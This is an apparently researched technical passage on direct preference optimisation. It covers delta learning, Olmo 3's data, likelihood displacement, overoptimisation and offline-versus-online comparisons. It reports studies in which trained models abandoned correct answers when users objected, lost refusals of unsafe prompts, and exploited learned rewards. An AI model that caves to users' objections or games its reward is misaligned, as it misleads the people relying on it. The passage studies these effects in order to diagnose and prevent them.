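In the example with lists, that is 65%, and more data from the same two models doesn't lower it. When many models write the responses, the one that often uses lists sometimes writes the rejected response, so lists predict the label less well. A trait that stronger models share, such as writing longer responses, still helps predict the label.

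Delta learning did much worse in their experiments. They started from the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They then regenerated all the responses, using a single pair of models for each new dataset. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models all gained from the original data. When trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B instead, three of the six got worse and the others gained little or nothing. Generating responses with more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models trained.

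Geng and colleagues had found that data from a single pair of models matched the original data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (55.0 to 54.8). The two teams used different models to write the responses and trained students of different sizes, and neither tested which difference explains the disagreement. Delta learning can work, but a developer can't assume that any pairing of a large model with a small one will work.

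### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers discovered the need for contrast by accident. They first tried to improve OLMo 2's preference data by having newer, stronger models write the responses, but this brought no benefit. *Olmo 3* gives the likely reason that all the responses were now so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed.

Their final dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of a pool of 23 open models, using a procedure that ensured a clear difference in quality. The other 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. The developers found that the two large parts improved different skills and worked best together.

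Blank and colleagues found that DPO had the side effect of making the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, for instance by insisting that the answer was wrong. On factual questions, the SFT model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time, and the model after DPO 32%. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs raised the rate to 35%, while training on only the GPT-judged pairs raised it less than half as much as the full dataset did.

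The Qwen3 pairs contain no examples of this behaviour for a filter to catch. Only 4% of the full dataset has more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. The difference is in the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 datasets made with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. Developers can avoid the problem more easily by testing the models before they write the responses than by reading the responses afterwards.

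### Rebuilding the pairs with iterative DPO

A fixed dataset also ages as the policy moves away from the responses in it. Iterative DPO renews the pairs in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on these new pairs.
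5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

Chen and colleagues quote a passage describing how Alibaba's Qwen2 team built its DPO pairs this way in 2024. The developer also has to choose a reference model for each round. Using the latest policy as the reference gives the new policy more freedom to change, but beta then limits only the movement within each round, so the policy can drift a long way over several rounds.

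Taking the two extremes makes the labels more reliable when the reward model's errors are random. Suppose the responses' true scores follow a normal distribution and the reward model adds independent noise with half the variance of those scores. The reward model would put two random responses in the wrong order about 20% of the time, but the best and worst of eight only about 1% of the time.

The reward model's systematic errors get worse, as they do in best-of-*n* sampling. If it scores responses with a certain flaw too highly, those responses tend to become the chosen ones, and DPO then trains the policy to prefer the flaw.

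Iterative DPO uses a reward model to label the response pairs, so the developer again has to train and test one. The developer also has to sample new responses, but only between rounds rather than at every training step, and still doesn't need a value model.

### What developers publish

Olmo 3 follows Tülu 3 in running DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both use AI judges for much or all of their preference data.

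In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (January 2026) used DPO as the last step in training an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web over many steps. Their SFT model made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored each attempt for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task, and kept only the pairs in which the chosen attempt had a higher score, about 21,000 in total. DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

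The team built this dataset from its own model's attempts, as in the first round of iterative DPO, but used a general language model to score them. They worked offline because online reinforcement learning was expensive and slow. In a trial, 50 steps used about $350 of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

Open projects like these may not be typical of the largest developers. Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs, and Lambert writes that outsiders do not know how the latest models balance human and AI labels. The open recipes also leave out some details. The Tülu 3 data do not show which model wrote each response, so Blank and colleagues could not work out how readily the models that wrote its chosen and rejected responses give in to users.

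## How direct training fails and how to notice it

The DPO loss can fall steadily while the policy gets worse. For each pair, the loss depends only on how far the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have moved from the reference model's. It therefore doesn't measure changes in responses outside the dataset, and it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely.

### When both responses become less likely

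Suppose beta is 0.1, and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. The implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is −ln σ(1.0) = 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start. But the chosen response is now about 148 (e<sup>5</sup>) times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if training had raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 5.

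The lost probability has to go to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one. To see which ones gain, the team ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the responses that gained most were variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the responses that gained most.

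The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is higher the more closely that vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder may point towards a third token. An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect:

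| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 80% | −2 | 22% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | 15% | −3 | 2% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 5% | +2 | 76% |

"No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), so one step in that direction changes each score by the first number in the token's vector. After the step, "No" is 14.5 times as likely as "Never", up from 5.3 times, and the loss has improved, but the model answers "Yes" three-quarters of the time.

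Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. To train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, they had each model write two responses to every prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model was trained on its own responses, so using such data does not by itself prevent displacement.

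The team's remedy is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar from the model's point of view. If *s<sub>c</sub>* and *s<sub>r</sub>* are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = s_c \cdot s_r - \|s_c\|^2$$

Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset. On subsets of UltraFeedback, a higher score always meant a larger fall in the chosen responses' likelihood, while the number of edits between the two responses was not a useful predictor. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse in refusal rates. Keeping more than 15% brought the problem back. Discarding so much data may be acceptable for one narrow behaviour, but it would be a serious loss for a general assistant.

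Another remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss that directly rewards making the chosen response more likely. This also stopped the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the chosen responses' likelihood held roughly steady with such a term, but it did not test the same setup without the term.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) changed DPO's loss. They showed that the original loss would be the same if the KL penalty covered only responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less. Their method, SquaredPO, divides beta by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference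 model's. If a rejected response's log-probability falls by 3, its implicit reward becomes −6.0 instead of DPO's −0.3, so a small change is enough to satisfy the loss. When they trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

In the training logs, displacement shows up as a growing margin with a falling chosen reward. *ACPO* (2026) gives an example from models that process images and text. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose briefly, then sank to about 2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. Under the paper's own method, the chosen reward was about 10 and the rejected reward about −20, a margin so similar that a plot of the margin alone would hardly distinguish the two runs.

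But a falling chosen reward is not always a fault. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Any policy that moves away from the reference model makes such samples less likely on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined. The fall matters more where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

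### Responses missing from the dataset

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) uses an example with three responses to show how far the lost probability can go. The dataset contains a single pair, in which A beats B, and C has not been compared with either.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
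| Policy from PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B equally often and never writes C, and the preference dataset only compares A with B, preferring A. If the policy gives A a probability of *a* and B a probability of *b*, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (*b*/*a*)<sup>β</sup>). This loss is zero when *b* is zero, whether *a* is 100% or 10%, so DPO does not penalize a policy that gives the remaining 90% to C. PPO avoids C because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

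Taken literally, the example does not apply to language models, because they give every response some probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. But the example still works if the reference model writes C 0.1% of the time. The DPO loss still leaves out C, whereas RLHF would penalise the policy in the middle row for its KL divergence of about 6 nats. PPO could still favour C if the reward model overrated it enough to outweigh the penalty.

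The proof that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy rules this case out by assuming that the comparisons cover every response, an assumption no real dataset comes close to meeting. Still, the example shows only that a bad policy can minimise the loss, not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues tested this by training small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncompared responses, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting the error.

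Contradictory labels constrain the policy even less. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss requires only that the odds of A relative to B stay the same as in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a policy can meet this requirement while almost always writing C. When they trained a small network on one pair of short sequences, DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

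Developers cannot identify C from the logged loss and rewards, so they have to sample from the policy and read the outputs. Iterative DPO helps because once the policy produces C often enough, C starts to appear in the new pairs, where it can be rejected. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term to the DPO loss that uses the policy's own samples, scored with the implicit reward. This method beat DPO and several forms of RLHF on the paper's benchmarks, but it brings back sampling during training.

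### Labels that look certain

Beta, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, has less effect when labels are one-sided. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite score gap, so the best policy never writes B, whatever the value of beta.

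This can happen even when people disagree. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the chosen response has won 100% of its recorded comparisons even if only 80% of people prefer it. Even with five labels per pair, an 80% preference would look unanimous about a third of the time. DPO can therefore keep lowering its loss at any beta by widening the margin.

A separate reward model learns from the same labels, but in practice its scores stay finite because developers regularise it or stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF. If the reward gap between A and B stops at 3 and beta is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by only about 20.

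Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a fixed target. Let *h* be the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities since the start of training:

$$h = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

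With beta at 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss increases if the gap changes by more or less than 5. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and everyone prefers A. IPO's best policy writes A 62% of the time with beta at 1, and 99.3% with beta at 0.1. DPO's best policy writes A every time at either beta. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on artificial problems with three or four responses. When beta was high in those tests, IPO stayed near the reference model and DPO did not.

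IPO limits the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, but both can still lose probability to other responses. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, the IPO loss at a beta of 0.1 is zero. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO too, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that responses missing from the comparisons remain unconstrained. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the model still favors the rejected response, because the fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the reference model makes the rejected response e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400, times as likely as the chosen one, shifting the difference in log-probability by the target of 5 leaves it 2.7 times as likely.

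*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection to losses of this type, including DPO and IPO. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a policy that improves on prompts where the reference model is weak must get worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model already matches this by writing A four times as often as B. The implicit margin starts at zero, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 50%, so DPO widens it until the prediction reaches 80%. With beta at 0.1, that raises the odds of A over B from 4:1 to about 4,000,000:1.

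Whether this counts as damage depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want a policy whose responses reflect the proportions of people's preferences, but a developer who wants the most popular answer every time may not mind. RLHF with the same reward and beta has the same best policy, so the example counts against the shared objective as much as against DPO. The problem with single labels is more specific to direct training. Hu and colleagues show that with one label per pair, the policy that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model. They attribute the reference model's remaining influence in practice to early stopping and other limits on training.

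Their method, EXPO, drops the implicit reward. One version fits the policy's own probabilities to the labels and adds a separate term that keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the example, the preference term is lowest when the policy writes A four times as often as B, so the reference model needs no correction. The team trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews, and on both, EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

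When labels are nearly certain, training accuracy in the logs gets close to 100%, the loss falls to near zero, and the margins keep growing. The easiest response is to stop training early.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO's results still improve and then decline in the familiar pattern, even though DPO has no separate proxy reward for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta to allow different amounts of KL divergence, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

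For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their reference models. With the loosest constraints, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or none.

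The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The formula they had used for best-of-*n* fitted about as well, so the results clearly show a peak but don't establish which formula describes it best.

Longer responses are an obvious possible cause of overoptimisation, since earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates the preference for length in its data. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but its win rates still peaked and fell, and the overoptimisation may even have been worse. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs held closer to the reference model, which suggests that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern first. The policy can still exploit other patterns when length is controlled.

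Newer evidence also indicates that DPO can overoptimise. He and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. The win rate of an RLHF run with GRPO did not decline over the range they tested, but DPO had the higher win rates at low divergence.

Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward shows where win rate peaks. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy may choose one from well past the peak.

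Raising beta is the simplest remedy, but the useful range can be narrow. In *GAW-PO* (2026), DPO did best with beta around 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. The paper's own method, which weights tokens differently, kept improving as beta fell. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the large beta DPO needs to avoid overfitting also limits what it can learn. It proposes χPO, which adds a stronger penalty than the KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared several fixes on summaries with beta at 0.01. Only χPO and the paper's new method, IS-DPO, avoided overoptimisation. IS-DPO reweights the examples to correct for the difference between the policy and the distribution that the responses came from.

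Such results may not carry over to other models and data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of tests.

### When another model wrote the pairs

Public datasets usually contain responses from models other than the one in training. The reference model may assign very low probability to both responses in a pair, so DPO adjusts probabilities for text that the policy would hardly ever write. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, and used separate models to score the responses.

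| Training | Helpfulness score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, second round | −3.27 | 99.7% |

Extra supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the dataset's safe responses raised the safety rate by 16 points. Some of that gain may come directly from imitating safe responses, but how much is unclear because the table has no result for the extra SFT without DPO. Removing pairs of two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful, because it had learned from those pairs to choose the more helpful answer. Iterative DPO made nearly all responses safe but also reduced helpfulness.

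The reference model can also assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO may stop correcting such pairs too soon. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one, and beta is 0.5. Once training has narrowed the gap between their log-probabilities by 4, the margin is 2 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

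Developers can check for mismatch before training by comparing the reference model's average log-probability per token on the dataset's responses with its average on its own samples. If the dataset's responses are much less likely, developers can fine-tune on the chosen responses first or have the model write new pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this choice as a setting to tune and compares six combinations of extra SFT and data sources. In several cases, DPO did better on random pairs of the model's own responses than on pairs of the best and worst. In iterative DPO, developers need to check the reference model in every round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy labels have biased one round's policy, using that policy as the next round's reference model passes the bias on.

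### What to log in every run

Most of these failures can occur while the loss and accuracy improve, so a useful log needs measurements on held-out pairs and on new samples from the policy:

- The chosen and rejected log-probabilities, recorded separately. An average can hide a group of chosen responses that have become far less likely, so Pipano and colleagues examined the change for every pair.
- The KL divergence, estimated from the policy's own samples. Log-ratios on the dataset's responses do not measure it.
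- The length of new responses, and their results on a few fixed tests that matter for the product, such as refusing unsafe requests or solving maths problems.
- Win rates against the reference model at several checkpoints, including some within the first quarter of the data. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a small decline is easy to miss.

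The last two items are where the lack of a separate reward model is most costly. A DPO policy's implicit reward is no substitute. Averaged over the policy's own samples, it equals beta times the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

With beta at 0.1, when a policy has moved 20 nats from the reference model, its responses have an average implicit reward of 2, whether they have improved or turned into nonsense. To find out which, the developer needs human judgements, an AI judge or a reward model trained separately from the policy.

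## Reward model or fixed dataset: what the comparisons show

In most head-to-head tests, DPO does worse than training with a reward model, although it uses the preference labels directly and so ought to do at least as well. A reward model fitted to a preference dataset cannot hold any information about people's preferences that the dataset lacks, because processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create it (the data processing inequality). Sampling new responses from the policy adds no such information either, because nobody judges them.

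The inequality limits what a perfect learner could learn from the data, and a real network may learn far less. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to recover them, but finding them is very hard. Similarly, the longer route may make the information in the labels easier to use.

Unlike DPO, RLHF uses a separate reward model and trains on new responses that the policy writes during training (online training) rather than on a fixed dataset (offline training). A comparison of PPO with DPO changes both things at once, so it can show which method performs better but not why.

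### Head-to-head tests from 2024

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with both PPO and DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO also beat iterative DPO, 36% to 28%. On SafeRLHF, starting from the same model, 55.4% of responses were safe after plain DPO and 99.5% after PPO. PPO's responses were also more helpful.

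The programming tests gave the most lopsided results. On the CodeContest problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. But PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so these results are only weak evidence about learned reward models.

The team also showed that whether PPO wins the comparison can depend on how well it is implemented. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, APPS, their first version of PPO solved 18.0%, far below the SFT model's 38.6% and iterative DPO's 34.2%. They then normalised the advantages, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, which raised PPO to 44.4%, above both.

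In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave both methods the same comparisons. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 56.8 across six benchmark categories.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

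PPO was ahead on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised the score by 6.3 points with either method. Compared with DPO, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The safety advantage came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO damaged safety badly and PPO damaged it less. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

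Unlike DPO's implicit reward, a separate reward model can be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback, the policy's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 but slightly lowered the policy's average.

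If one finished model beats another, its training method may simply have optimised harder. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The offline and online runs both used the IPO loss and started with the same preference dataset. The offline runs trained on the responses in that dataset, while the online runs trained on the policy's own responses, labelled by a preference model fitted to the dataset. They scored the results with a separate gold model.

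On all four tasks, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, and the online runs reached a higher peak. Their lead was clear for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning is unlikely to explain the lead, because the team tried many settings for the offline runs but used one fixed set for the online runs.

Tang and colleagues found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying which of two responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses. Larger policies did not close the gap, and neither wider coverage nor better responses in the dataset convincingly accounted for it. Filling the dataset with responses close to those the starting model would write did help.

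Tajwar and colleagues also reported an advantage for online training in 2024, but the two methods they compared did not have equal data. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the reward model in that work had learned from a larger set of outside preferences, so its success is unsurprising.

### How new the responses need to be

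Online training takes a lot of compute time largely because it must keep pausing for the policy to generate responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often these pauses are needed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how many training steps passed before they updated the model generating the responses to the latest policy. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the responses.

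Every version used the same scorers, which were software that checked the answers to maths problems and a public reward model for chat. The experiment therefore compares newer responses with older ones, and does not compare results with and without a reward model. For the scores in the table, GPT-4-1106 judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

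| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new writer every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new writer every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

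Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the available improvement in maths, even though its pairs came from the model it was training. On-policy data becomes outdated as the model trains, but slowly enough that, on maths, updating the model that writes the responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The less frequent schedule is attractive for large models because many machines can write responses in parallel between updates without waiting for the trainer.

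Chat needed more frequent updates. Training was too unstable with an interval of 100 steps, but 10 steps worked about as well as 5. On Arena-Hard, the 5-step version scored higher with GPT-4o as the judge, while the 10-step version scored slightly higher with GPT-4-1106, by 61.1 to 58.5. DPO and GRPO gave broadly similar results when both trained on fresh responses, so the improvement does not depend on using a reinforcement learning algorithm.

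Some of the chat improvement may be overoptimisation. The reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during the online runs, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. Online training on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3% and kept the improvement in chat.

### When the two routes should agree

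Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned the puzzle into a theorem. They showed that both routes lead to the same policy if three conditions hold:

- The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards.
- Every stage of training finds its exact optimum.
- When there is a reference model, the policy network can represent the best policies.

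The simplest case has no reference model and sets beta to 1, with a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty. The best policy for a reward *r* is then proportional to e<sup>*r*</sup>. Suppose that the first stage searches only among rewards that are the log-probabilities of some policy, and finds that *r* = ln *π* fits the labels best. The second stage then computes

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

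The denominator is 1 because probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning returns the policy that the first stage already found, and direct training finds the same policy.

Rafailov and colleagues originally argued that the two routes lead to the same policy when unlimited comparisons cover every response. This version of the theorem needs neither unlimited comparisons nor full coverage, so a shortage of data does not by itself separate the routes. It does assume perfect optimisation over identical sets of functions. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, which makes the sets look nearly identical in practice. The theorem therefore makes the experimental gap more puzzling, and narrows the search for its cause to how real training departs from these assumptions.

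### A controlled test with summaries

Swamy and colleagues compared DPO with a two-stage route that uses a reward model, training Pythia models on the Reddit summary comparisons. The DPO policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same data. In the two-stage route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. This amounts to one round of iterative DPO. Both routes used the same optimiser, settings and number of training steps, and only the pairs differed.

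With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used smaller fractions of the dataset. A further round starting from the finished DPO policy also improved that policy, without new human labels. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that DPO had not.

The team then checked several explanations:

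- **DPO's hold on the reference model is weaker.** Missing comparisons do leave DPO poorly constrained, but both routes used the same DPO loss here and the gap remained.
- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier**, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues were sufficient. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online stage barely changed the win rate.
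- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The team built a narrower dataset containing only the SFT model's responses, with GPT-4o as the labeller. A round of online training on top of DPO still improved the policy.

On the narrower dataset, one round starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO instead of beating it, which limits the main finding. When the fixed responses already come from the starting model, the first round replaces GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's approximation of them and changes little else. Part of the usual gap therefore probably comes from using datasets written by other models, as Tang and colleagues' results also suggest.

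The explicit reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than implicit rewards from the same network. Of the implicit rewards, the one without a reference model was more accurate than DPO's. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation starts from the common observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a scorer needs to learn only that a good path reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

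If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage of RLHF will tend to find a simple reward. The second stage then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches all the policies the network can express. Most of these aren't best for any simple reward, and with limited data DPO may settle on one of them. RLHF's narrower search would explain how training a reward model first can help even though it adds no information.

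Judging summaries doesn't seem to require a large network. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement.

The team also tested this explanation. If it is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. In one such task, the model wrote two-word summaries, which involved almost no planning. Online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was a summary's overlap with a human-written one, measured by ROUGE. To judge by that standard, a model would need to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

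Both results match the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to do better. Since the human summary is hard to predict from the post alone, the learned reward model may also have been too poor to help.

### Judging well without writing well

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a network trained with an implicit reward can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. This contradicts the common argument that implicit rewards are less accurate because the network must learn to do both, since it has to raise the probability of correct responses to give them a high reward.

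Suppose a network has to give every correct response a reward at least δ above every incorrect one. Starting from the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by e<sup>δ/β</sup>, leave the others alone, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Every correct response now beats every incorrect one by exactly δ, and the total probability of a correct response satisfies

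$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

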